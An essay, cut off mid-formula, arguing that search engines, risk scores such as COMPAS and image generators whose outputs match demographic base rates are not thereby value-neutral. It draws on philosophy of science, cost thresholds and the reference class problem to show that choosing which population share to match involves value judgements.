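# Whether Outputs That Match Demographic Base Rates Are Value-Neutral

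## The claim that a system only reflects society

Search engines, risk scores and image generators often give different results for different demographic groups. A search for a job title may show mostly men, and one racial group may receive higher risk scores than another. A common defence, here called the reflection claim, is that such a system is value-neutral because its outputs only reproduce the distribution found in society.

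The best-known example of this claim dates from June 2016, when Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old in Virginia, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned mostly police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned smiling groups of friends. Twitter users shared the video more than 60,000 times, and some called Google racist. The BBC's *'Three black teenagers' Google search sparks Twitter row* quotes a company spokeswoman, who said image results are "a reflection of content from across the web". She said they depend on how often types of image appear there and how people describe them, so unpleasant portrayals online can affect what a query returns. She added that the results "don't reflect Google's own opinions or beliefs".

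Google used the idea of reflection twice in its statement, once to say where the results come from and once to deny that they express a view. It did not mention society either time. Google said the results matched the web, but did not say whether the web resembles the actual teenage population.

Reporters and commentators extended the claim from the web to society. A USA Today report carried by KREM described Google as "merely reflecting back the biases that exist in society", although the emailed statement it quoted refers only to what is on the web. Quartz's *Google search isn't racist, society is* called Google a mirror, and HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* said "It's not them, it's us".

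The Guardian's opinion article *The 'three black teenagers' search shows it is society, not Google* (2016) explained that Google neither takes the pictures nor labels them. Publishers attach descriptions, known as alt tags, which the search engine matches to queries. The pictures for Alli's queries came mostly from stock photography and news sites. Stock agencies sell to advertisers, who want pictures of white models, partly because white people are the majority in Britain and the United States and partly, the writer argued, because companies doubt that white customers will buy from Black models. News sites caption crime stories with phrases such as "black teenager". HuffPost UK added that weak demand for stock pictures of Black teenagers lets the mugshots rank higher.

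This is a plausible account of where the mugshots came from, but it uses "society" in two senses. The Guardian article cites a study by the campaign group Color of Change, which found that Black people made up 51% of those arrested for violent crime in New York City while their arrests received 75% of the news coverage. If those figures are right, the news overstated Black people's share even of arrests, and a search engine that copied the news perfectly would copy the overstatement too. On this account, the engine reflected what people buy, publish and fear. That is different from how many teenagers of each race commit crimes, and results that reflect the first accurately can misrepresent the second.

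Other details from that year show how closely search results followed the content of web pages. Splinter's *'Black teenagers' vs. 'white teenagers'* reported that, within days, the results for Alli's queries were full of side-by-side comparisons from news articles about his video, though nothing about American teenagers had changed. A few months earlier, a student, Bonnie Kamona, had searched for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" and found pictures of Black women. Some of these came from articles protesting against racist attitudes to hair, so the search engine had picked up an association from writers who rejected it. Results also differed between search engines. HuffPost UK noted that Bing gave results similar to Google's for the teenagers, but the USA Today report found that a search for "black grandma" led to pornography on Google and to a television documentary and a pair of boots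 on its rivals.

Several people in that report resisted the defence. Safiya Umoja Noble, then a professor at UCLA, asked who was responsible for Google's algorithm if Google was not. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan said that technology companies willingly block content that might cost them advertising, but when the problem is subtler, they offer the excuse that objective algorithms acted on users' own behaviour. Danny Sullivan, a longtime observer of Google, accepted that it was reflecting the web and "the problems of society as a whole", but thought it could still adjust its results for generic searches. Alli did not believe that Google was racist, but thought it should have more control.

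The commentators who attributed the outputs to society were mostly answering the charge that Google was racist, and they may well have rebutted it. But a company can have no racist intent and still run a system that isn't value-neutral, so rebutting that charge doesn't show that the system only reflects society.

### Base rates, training data and kinds of output

A base rate is the share of a population that has some trait, such as the share of chief executives who are women. For jobs in the United States, the usual source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which tracks the sex and race of workers in each occupation through a monthly household survey. Training data are the examples a machine-learning system learns patterns from, such as past loan files or photographs with captions. Developers run an algorithm that finds these patterns, rather than writing a rule that plumbers are men.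 If nine in ten pictures captioned "plumber" show a man, the algorithm will find that pattern in the same way it finds that plumbers appear with pipes and wrenches.

How base rates reach users depends on what a system produces. A search engine ranks material that already exists, as it did for Alli. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists ranking signals that include the words of the query, links from prominent websites, the searcher's location and aggregated data on how people interact with results, with weights that vary by query. The top row of images is therefore not a random sample of the web.

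COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a higher-risk label. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. It argued that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different base rates of reoffending in the two groups, and that the scores are equally accurate for both once an analyst accounts for those rates.

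An invented example shows why base rates matter so much here. Suppose a high score means a 60% chance of re-arrest and a low score a 20% chance, whatever the defendant's race. If police later re-arrest 50% of one group and 30% of another, then 75% of the first group and 25% of the second must have had high scores. Among people who were never re-arrested, 60% of the first group had a high score, compared with 14% of the second. False alarms are therefore much more common in the first group, even though a given score means the same chance of re-arrest in both. Whether this explains the whole gap in COMPAS is disputed. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender.

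Generative systems produce new text and images, so there is no existing page or later event to compare their output with. WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports on a review of hundreds of videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora, in which pilots and chief executives were men and flight attendants and receptionists were women. A defender can say that most pilots are men, which is the simplest form of the claim that a system only reflects society, but this does not settle whether the system is justified in showing only male pilots.

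### What "reflects" runs together

The claim that a system only reflects society involves at least four things: the world, meaning people and what they do; the records that institutions make of it, such as arrest files and labour surveys; the sources that the system draws on; and its outputs. The claim means that nothing important is lost or added at any step from the world to the outputs.

Statisticians have studied the step from world to record more than any other. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the data used to train a model and the world as it currently is. Some of this bias comes from sampling. Police can re-arrest only people whom a judge has released, so the training data for a pretrial risk score usually leave out everyone who stayed in jail. Some comes from measurement, as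 when arrests stand in for crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's share of crime. The paper distinguishes statistical bias from "societal bias", in which the data may be accurate but describe something objectionable. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) applies the distinction to search and recommendation, using the example of redlining, the denial of mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Data may correctly record where people live, even though many of them would live elsewhere if there had been no discrimination.

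How closely a system's sources match official records depends on the system. Developers train a risk score on official records, so its sources and the records are nearly the same. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, learned from more than five billion captioned images that a program had gathered from the internet, and BLS tables played no part in that training. If its pictures of lawyers match the BLS figures, that is because of what people photograph, caption and post.

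Companies have tended to claim only that a system's outputs reflect its sources, not that those sources reflect society. Google did so in 2016. Stability AI did the same when reporters asked about the stereotypes described in Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Its spokesperson replied that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on", which would be just as true of a model trained on an unrepresentative dataset.

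### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the reflection claim runs as follows.

1. The outputs match the sources.
2. The sources match society.
3. There is one obvious distribution to match.
4. Matching a fact requires no value judgement.

Therefore the outputs are value-neutral.

This argument is a reconstruction. Neither Google nor Stability AI asserted all of it, and the 2016 commentators made the claim about society without giving the rest much thought. But an argument from reflection to neutrality needs something like each premise. The first two together imply that the outputs match the world. The third is easy to overlook, but it is needed because if several distributions were equally good candidates, somebody would have to choose among them, and that choice could involve values even if the matching itself did not. The fourth is needed to infer that the outputs are neutral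 because they are accurate.

Training is more or less meant to make a model's outputs match its sources. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that predictive models are often well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the people given a 60% risk turn out to have the outcome. By default, then, one should expect the models to "faithfully reflect disparities found in the input data". An algorithm has no general way to distinguish a pattern worth learning (smoking goes with cancer) from a stereotype (girls like pink), because the distinction depends on social norms rather than the data. Critics of these systems accept that outputs reflect the data as readily as defenders do. The first complaint in Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) is that AI systems learn from an unequal past, which assumes that they pick up what is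 in the records.

The premise that sources match society is appealing because millions of people write the web, mostly while describing the world around them, and no editor decides how often "nurse" appears near "she". There is also evidence for it. Turkish has gender-neutral pronouns, so a program translating one into English has to pick "he" or "she". *Introduction* reports a test with dozens of occupation words in which two factors together almost perfectly predicted the choice: the balance of women and men in the job according to labour statistics, and writers' habit of using "he" when the sex is unknown. So the text did carry the real proportions, but mixed with a writing habit that doesn't reflect who does the job.

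For job titles, it also seems obvious which distribution to match. A search for "CEO" returns pictures of chief executives, and a government table gives the proportion of chief executives who are women. Critics use the same tables. Bloomberg's reporters compared Stable Diffusion's images of workers with BLS data, which they called a reasonable benchmark because so much online material comes from the United States. The study behind BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* compared ChatGPT's pictures of British and American doctors with workforce figures. Because critics and defenders use the same figures, the figures can seem beyond dispute. Such comparisons are harder to make where no statistics exist. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) concerns stories about animals, which labour surveys don't cover.

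The last premise rests on the difference between reporting something and endorsing it. A demographer who reports that few chief executives are women has not said that few should be. Google relies on this difference when it denies that its results express its opinions, and so does much of the industry's rhetoric. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) recounts that technology companies have long used neutrality to deflect criticism, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, assured Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". The premise also seems plausible because an operator who keeps to the real proportions appears to have decided nothing, while one who departs from them has to decide in which direction and how far, and must presumably have some reason for it.

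## What it means for a system to be value-neutral

The argument moves from accuracy to neutrality through its fourth premise, that matching a fact requires no value judgement. Whether that premise is true depends on what "value-neutral" means, and people use the term in at least three ways. A system is neutral in procedure if no outside value shapes how it reaches a result, neutral in content if its outputs are accurate, and neutral in effect if its use neither helps nor harms any group.

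A system can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how school boards around Toronto filled their online classes in 2020. They assigned children to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order of surname, but hiring ran late, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after everyone else. Nobody's opinion of Chinese-Canadians had entered the procedure, and every child was in the right alphabetical place, but the effect was not neutral. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Asian people are therefore more likely to be served last when a rule follows alphabetical order. How much that matters depends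 on what the rule distributes. Stinson once supervised an exam in which all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian, but the sorting did not disadvantage them because their hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others.

Accurate content can also come from a procedure that isn't neutral. Suppose an operator worried about bad press has engineers adjust the image results for "CEO" by hand until the share of women equals the share in the BLS tables. The results now match the workforce, but only because the company was protecting its reputation. The reflection claim starts from content (the outputs match society) and ends with something closer to procedure (the company has taken no side). Critics often reply by pointing to effects, so each side can be right in its own sense of "neutral" without having answered the other.

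### Neutrality relative to an aim

On the philosopher Phillips-Brown's account of neutral procedure, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. The account is modeled on science, which aims at truth. A researcher who discards evidence that a virus came from a laboratory, because publishing it might start a war, is not doing neutral research, however good the motive. By the same standard, neither a tour guide who takes visitors to shops that pay kickbacks nor a photocopier that won't copy banknotes is neutral.

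On the standard view, search engines aim at relevance. "Aim" here means the purpose that makes something a search engine, not its owner's goal, which may be profit. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. If Google did put its own pages above more relevant ones, its search was not neutral by this definition.

This definition creates a difficulty for the reflection claim, because it makes matching society neither necessary nor sufficient for neutrality. A search engine designed to return relevant results is not thereby designed to match the share of women among chief executives. It could rank purely by relevance and return results that look nothing like the workforce. An operator who tuned the results to labour statistics would be adding an outside value, representativeness, unless the searcher wanted a representative picture.

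Phillips-Brown goes further and argues that no search engine can be neutral, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine has two pages to rank. A long page explains how hurricanes form, describes the little-remembered Hurricane Hortense and discusses forest fires. A short page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but the short page does better on salience, since people talk about Katrina more, and on similarity, since tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are. Which page is more relevant overall depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and the concept of relevance doesn't determine those weights. The engine must still rank one page first, so some value other than relevance must help set the weights.

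The same problem arises with pictures of chief executives. A photograph of a famous one is salient, one of an unknown executive may be more typical, and a stock picture of somebody in a suit may be the easiest to recognise. An engine that weights salience heavily will show whoever the press writes about most.

One objection is that the searcher's purpose fixes the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks. If they both typed the same question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each of them. Phillips-Brown accepts this, and also that some purposes settle the weights completely. But a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no particular fact in mind, and her curiosity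 doesn't determine whether information about Katrina matters more than an explanation of how storms form.

This reply requires only that some searches resemble the child's, and a bare query such as "CEO" often seems to. The reply is weaker when the searcher has a definite task. If a student wants to see what proportion of chief executives are women, a representative set of pictures is the most relevant result, and the reflection claim is most plausible in such cases.

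Another option would be to choose at random, which many people regard as the essence of fairness. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from the six names, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first tosses a coin to pick the party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. Anyone selecting pictures of chief executives at random must likewise decide what to select from.

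Phillips-Brown thinks outside values unavoidably *supplement* relevance, meaning that they decide between pages that relevance leaves unranked. But relevance does rank some pages, because some are more relevant than others on every dimension. For the query "LeBron James", a page about the basketball player is more relevant than a philosopher's homepage. Outside values *override* relevance when they push a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the EU accused Google of doing, and an operator can avoid that. The argument depends on there being no correct way to weigh the dimensions of a concept like relevance. Most philosophers who discuss this find it intuitive, but a few dispute it.

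A company could instead make the more modest claim that values of one particular kind, such as political ones, play no role in its rankings. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality and thinks it possible. It would answer the charge that the company tried to favour somebody, but not every complaint. Suppose an engine gives salience a lot of weight, for no political reason, and therefore ranks pages about a small, little-known party lower. The party can fairly complain that the operator could just as well have used other weights. It would have no such complaint if its pages were less relevant on any weighting. By the same reasoning, women who run companies may have a grievance against an engine that shows mostly famous men, even if nobody who built it considered the sex of the people shown.

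Whether a system is value-neutral does not determine whether it is good or bad. A search engine that blocks images of child abuse overrides relevance, and almost everyone thinks it should. On Phillips-Brown's view, the important question is which outside values shape the results and how, so a company cannot defend what it does just by claiming to be neutral.

### When the aim is truth

The neutrality of search may be easy to challenge because relevance is such a loose aim. A risk score has a more definite aim. COMPAS, the program that scores criminal defendants, is supposed to estimate a fact about the future. A defender can say that such a program needs no value besides truth, but Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that other values come in even when truth is the only aim. The argument is meant to apply even to a superhuman engineer with no interests to protect, so it does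 not depend on injustice that data may record or on commercial pressures on engineers.

A machine-learning program generalises from cases it has seen to cases it has not, and any finite set of cases fits many different generalisations. Philosophers call this underdetermination. To get a prediction, somebody has to add an assumption that isn't in the data, such as a preference for simple patterns. Engineers do this when they choose a type of model or a loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts in training.

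Most defenders of scientific objectivity accept the value-free ideal, which holds that only values serving truth, not moral or political ones, should influence an inference. The usual list of such values comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this view, a program would be value-free if its engineer based every design choice on those values.

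One of Johnson's two arguments against the ideal, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that nobody can cleanly separate values that serve truth from social values. In 1992, the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for both sexes, after trials that did not account for average differences in metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity. The trial researchers treated the male body as the standard case, as their society did, so the simplest theory fitted men.

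This example may not show as much as that. A defender can reply that the researchers fell short on accuracy, which is also on Kuhn's list, and that ordinary science eventually corrected the mistake. The example does support the narrower point that when simplicity and accuracy conflict, somebody has to decide how much accuracy, and for whom, is worth the extra complication. Kuhn's list gives no rule for deciding this, though he recognised that his values often conflict.

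### The cost of being wrong

Johnson's other argument, from what philosophers call inductive risk, is harder to rebut. Its classic source is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question. We would want stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

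Johnson gives a modern example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. Accuracy of 75% would be annoying but acceptable if the program only switched on the lights in an office, but far too low if it were used in a self-driving car.

The point has an exact form. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule that a program should predict whichever class has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will be re-arrested. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, flagging someone whom the police would not have re-arrested, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, failing to flag someone whom they would. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because flagging is a mistake only if there would have been no re-arrest. The expected cost of not flagging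 is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, and falls to 0.1 if the reverse is true.

The choice of costs can greatly change how groups compare. In the earlier invented example of base rates, people with high scores had a 60% chance of re-arrest and people with low scores had a 20% chance. High scores went to 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The table shows whom the rule would flag.

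| Cost of a false positive to a false negative | Threshold | Flagged in the group with more high scores | Flagged in the group with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The scores and the base rates are the same in every row, but the gap between the groups is 50 percentage points in the middle row and zero in the other two. Under this rule, 0.5 is the right threshold only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, so it is not a neutral setting. Someone who thinks it is worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one will reject it. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 without thinking about it still acts as if the two errors were equally bad.

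Johnson reads the dispute over COMPAS as one in which both sides appeal to the harm done by wrong predictions. Unless two groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect, no score can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also give them the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, so somebody has to decide which of these matters most. People who want equal false-positive rates are in effect arguing that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does too much harm, especially in a justice system that already treats them worse. People who defend such scores argue that judges working without them would probably make more biased decisions.

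### Reporting only the probability

Rudner's argument depends on its first premise, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) rejected this premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He agreed that we would want more confidence in a batch of polio vaccine than in a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. But he argued that the hypothesis that a vaccine is free from active polio virus doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be, because that depends on how the vaccine is used. The same probability could be high enough if the vaccine is for pet monkeys and too low if it is for children. Since a scientific law bears on a great many actions, wrongly accepting it has no single degree of seriousness for the scientist to weigh.

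Under the threshold rule, the scientist supplies *p* and the user decides how bad each kind of mistake would be. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, describes its product in much this way. Johnson reports that its guide for practitioners sets out five steps, and that the program contributes to the first, assessment. People then interpret the results, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. A judge might use the same score to decide on bail or who should get help in avoiding another offence, and a mistake would have different consequences in each case.

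Rudner anticipated this move, arguing that someone who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders reply that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance, and for an ideal reasoner they may be right. But a statistician's estimate comes from a model that somebody built, and Johnson notes arguments that early choices, such as the type of probability distribution, carry their risk of error through to the final number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they have to communicate their results.

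The form of the output matters for algorithms as well. Phillips-Brown imagines a program that labels foster children as being at low, medium or high risk of abuse if they return to their families. The aim of sorting them doesn't determine whether "high" should begin at 10%, 20% or 50%, so the designers have to choose. A caseworker who sees only the label doesn't get the probability, which is what Jeffrey wanted scientists to report.

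Johnson's main answer is that even if Jeffrey is right that updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence is value-free, most machine-learning programs would still fall outside the ideal, because they also classify new cases and act on the result. The argument that nobody can separate the two kinds of value would apply even to the updating. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores sway rulings, so the division of labour between program and judge is less clean in practice than Northpointe's guide suggests.

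Jeffrey's reply helps most with systems that only report a number, but it does little for search engines and image generators. A search for "CEO" returns particular pictures in a particular order, not the probability that a chief executive is a man. Similarly, a generator asked for a picture of one doctor has to produce a particular picture.

The fourth premise is therefore partly right. Once someone has fixed the population, the categories and the source of the figures, checking whether a set of outputs matches those figures takes no more moral judgement than counting does. But building a system that produces the outputs involves choosing weights and thresholds and deciding which errors matter, even if the outputs match the figures.

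### Neutral in the sense of unedited

Someone can defend a system as value-neutral without claiming that it is free of every value. Tene and Polonetsky (2017), in *Taming the Golem*, probably offer the best version of this defence. They distinguish "policy-neutral" algorithms, which operate without active editorial control, from "policy-directed" ones, which designers build to promote an agenda. They accept that people write every algorithm and that its parameters are never neutral, but argue that unintended bias in the code still differs from a deliberate attempt to steer people.

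Tene and Polonetsky illustrate the difference with three examples. A navigation app that sends a driver home by a longer route to reduce city congestion may do some good, but the driver would want to know. When Google's results for the word "Jew" included links to hate groups, the company left the ranking alone and put an explanation at the top of the page. A retailer may open a shop in a poor neighbourhood even though its algorithm predicts low profits, in which case the managers make a policy decision without changing the calculation. Tene and Polonetsky want companies to disclose when an algorithm is policy-directed, much as publishers have to label advertisements.

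The reflection claim can be true in this sense. A company that has not tried to make chief executives look male is different from one that has, even if their results are identical, and a user could reasonably trust the first more. The absence of such an attempt is close to what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, which is possible, and it fits Google's 2016 statement that the results did not express its opinions. Tene and Polonetsky also doubt that companies should correct unequal results, but one can accept their distinction without sharing that doubt.

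Tene and Polonetsky concede that algorithms lie on a spectrum between policy-neutral and policy-directed, and some of their own cases are hard to place on it. The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel matched users with people of their own race even when they had ticked "no preference" for ethnicity. The company said such users still tended to prefer their own ethnicity. Tene and Polonetsky treat the algorithm as policy-neutral because it was designed only to produce successful dates. Yet the developers could have taken their users at their word. They had to decide whether people's stated wishes or their past behaviour should count for more, and that is a value judgement, even if nobody at the company had a racial agenda.

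The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements mentioning arrest records more often than searches for names common among white Americans. Tene and Polonetsky attribute this to which advertisements users had clicked on, and say the advertising service mirrors a biased society. But they also classify the service as policy-directed, because Google sets ethical standards for advertisers and users don't expect unaltered truth from advertisements. So by their account, a system can mirror society without being policy-neutral. They classify systems by whether anyone has edited the results and what users expect, not by how well the outputs match a population. Their distinction also leaves open whether an operator who knows of an inequality and leaves it alone is neutral, which depends on whether the status quo is a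 fair baseline.

### Biased by which standard

People who call a system neutral often just mean that it isn't biased. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral or legal, among others, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They cite Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the whole population. The figures alone can't establish whether either is morally biased, because that depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and why the numbers look as they do.

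Suppose an image generator produces a hundred aerospace engineers, eight of them women. Its output is almost exactly unbiased relative to the occupational share and heavily biased relative to the population. If fifty are women, the reverse is true. Both descriptions are correct, so a company that answers a charge of bias by citing the BLS has shown only that its system meets one of the two standards.

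A standard may also depend on what a system is for. Danks and London note that a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic may be statistically unbiased for driving in Pittsburgh but badly biased for the United States as a whole. They add that designers sometimes have reason to accept one bias in order to avoid another. If a program will help allocate healthcare, and so influence the future population, its designers might train it on the distribution they think is right instead of the one they observe, accepting statistical bias to avoid moral bias. Danks and London conclude that calling an algorithm biased without specifying a standard is uninformative, and the same must be true of calling it unbiased.

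Kelly holds more generally, in *Bias* (2022), that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. We criticise a referee who favours one team for departing from a norm of impartiality, but we don't blame a weighted coin for departing from the standard set by fair coins. Kishore's 2024 review of *Bias* notes that, on this view, meeting one important norm can require departing from another. If so, it may be impossible for a system to be unbiased in every respect.

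Kelly's critics dispute parts of this. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a sense of "bias" that carries no criticism. If Berker is right, a gap between a system's outputs and the BLS figures should not count as bias until someone shows that the system ought to match them, and "deviation" would be the safer word. A reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that some systematic departures from a rule aren't biases at all. A basketball referee who always confuses two kinds of foul, but equally for both teams, is incompetent rather than biased.

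The *Notre Dame* reviewer also disagrees with Kelly about misleading evidence, which bears on the reflection claim. People long ago believed that the sun went round the earth because that was how it looked. Kelly counts systematic error of this kind as bias, since it departs from a norm of accuracy. The reviewer thinks the relevant norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, so these people were wrong but not biased. A search engine that faithfully reproduces a distorted web is likewise unbiased by the reviewer's norm, because it fits what it had to go on, but biased by Kelly's, because it gives a false picture of the world. When Google replied to Alli's video that its results reflected content on the web, it relied on a norm like the reviewer's, while someone who objects that the results misrepresent Black teenagers relies on one like Kelly's.

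## Choosing which population share to match

In July 2013, women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO". *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, compared such results with labour statistics. According to BLS figures for 2012, 27% of US chief executives were women. Google showed far too few women by that measure, as the University of Washington said when it announced the study. The Atlantic's *Be Careful What You Google* (2015) reported the same research but explained the mostly male faces by noting that women led only two dozen Fortune 500 companies, or less than 5%. If that is the real share, the 2013 results showed more than twice as many women as they should have to match it.

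Both figures may well be right. The BLS category covers people who run organisations of any size, whereas the Fortune 500 are the largest American companies by revenue. The figures are a few years apart, but that doesn't explain a gap between 5% and 27%. Someone who types "CEO" might have either group in mind, or neither. A defender of Google and a critic could therefore each cite an accurate statistic and reach opposite verdicts on the same hundred pictures. This counts against the third premise of the reflection claim, which holds that there is one obvious distribution to match.

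### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a particular man of 50 is to reach 80. He smokes, runs marathons and lives in Glasgow, and the proportion of people who reach 80 differs between smokers, marathon runners and Glaswegians. All these proportions are facts, but none is obviously *his* chance. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that theories that define probability as frequency and their main rivals all face versions of the problem. He thought that part of it disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. On this view, the man has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no chance independent of any condition. The practical question of which to rely on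 remains.

A base rate such as "the share of chief executives who are women" has no definite value until somebody specifies a place, a date and a definition of "chief executive". The statistics can't determine which place, date and definition to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues, more hopefully, that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem, and that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently, though they can't solve it for a single individual. Such tools are promising for a lender, who eventually learns which borrowers repaid. They help less with pictures of chief executives, because no later event reveals which population the pictures should have resembled.

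Comparing outputs with "society" involves several choices, including which year's data to use. The BLS share of women among chief executives had risen to 33.0% by 2025, and *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as one of its comparisons. A system that still matched the 2012 figure exactly would have been six percentage points too low in 2025.

Another choice is between the people who now hold a job and those entering it. Suppose 20% of the workers in a profession are women. Each year a tenth of the workforce leaves, women and men at the same rate, and half of their replacements are women. After ten years, women would still make up only about 40% of the profession. Pictures that matched the current workforce would suit a patient or client who wants to know whom to expect, but they would mislead a school-leaver who wants to know who would train alongside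 her.

The choice of country affects the population share much more for some traits than for others. In the population figures that Zheng and colleagues collected for 12 places, women's share ranges only from 48.4% in India to 51.4% in South Africa, but Christians make up about 2% of people in India and 85% in South Africa. A request for "a doctor" that names no country doesn't specify which country's figure to use, or whether to use a worldwide one.

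Even the list of groups is a choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* has separate columns for white, Black and Asian workers. The bureau treats Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic worker can be of any race. Zheng and colleagues instead use eight American categories from the 2020 census, and count everyone who is Hispanic under "Hispanic or Latino" rather than under a racial group. A Black Hispanic engineer would therefore count as Black in the bureau's table but as Hispanic or Latino in theirs. For Brazil, they use the country's own five categories. The largest, *parda* (mixed or brown), has no equivalent in the American list.

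### From comparator to target

Zheng and colleagues start from a result opposite to Google's. They asked each of six leading language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. The obvious comparisons are women's share of current chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) and an equal split (50.0%). Another possible comparison is women's share of everyone in work, which was 47% in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

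All six models overshot every one of these figures, so the choice between them here affects the size of the gap but not its direction. It also determines whether the complaint is that the outputs misrepresent who runs American companies (at 33.0%) or that they give men less than an equal place in fiction (at 50.0%). The second complaint would apply even if every real chief executive were a woman.

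To keep such questions apart, Zheng and colleagues distinguish a comparator from a target. A comparator is any distribution that an evaluator compares with the outputs. A target is a comparator that the evaluator adopts as the standard the outputs should meet. Both the 27% and the 5% can serve as comparators for the 2013 search results. Anyone who calls 11% too low or high enough has made one of them a target, and needs a reason for that choice beyond the statistic itself.

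Invented people show especially clearly why the choice of population share needs a reason. A fictional chief executive has no true sex for the model to get wrong, so only the pattern across many characters can be wrong, and only relative to some standard.

Zheng and colleagues hold that an evaluator must make four commitments to justify a target. First, the evaluator must decide what the outputs distribute, for what use, and what counts as one output. Second, they must identify the people whose representation counts and defend that choice. Third, they must set a rule for how much weight each of those people gets. Fourth, they must choose the data and categories used to measure the result. An evaluator who can't defend one of these steps has no target and should say so.

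Their own construction concerns ordinary fiction set in the present. What the outputs distribute, on their account, is the possibility of appearing as a chief executive, a nurse or a cleaner in a given society, and each main character counts once. The people who count are the residents of the place named in the prompt. Every resident gets the same weight, because nobody has offered a reason to favour some over others. If there are *N* residents with weight *w* each, and *n* of them belong to a group, the group's target share is

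*wn* / *wN* = *n* / *N*,

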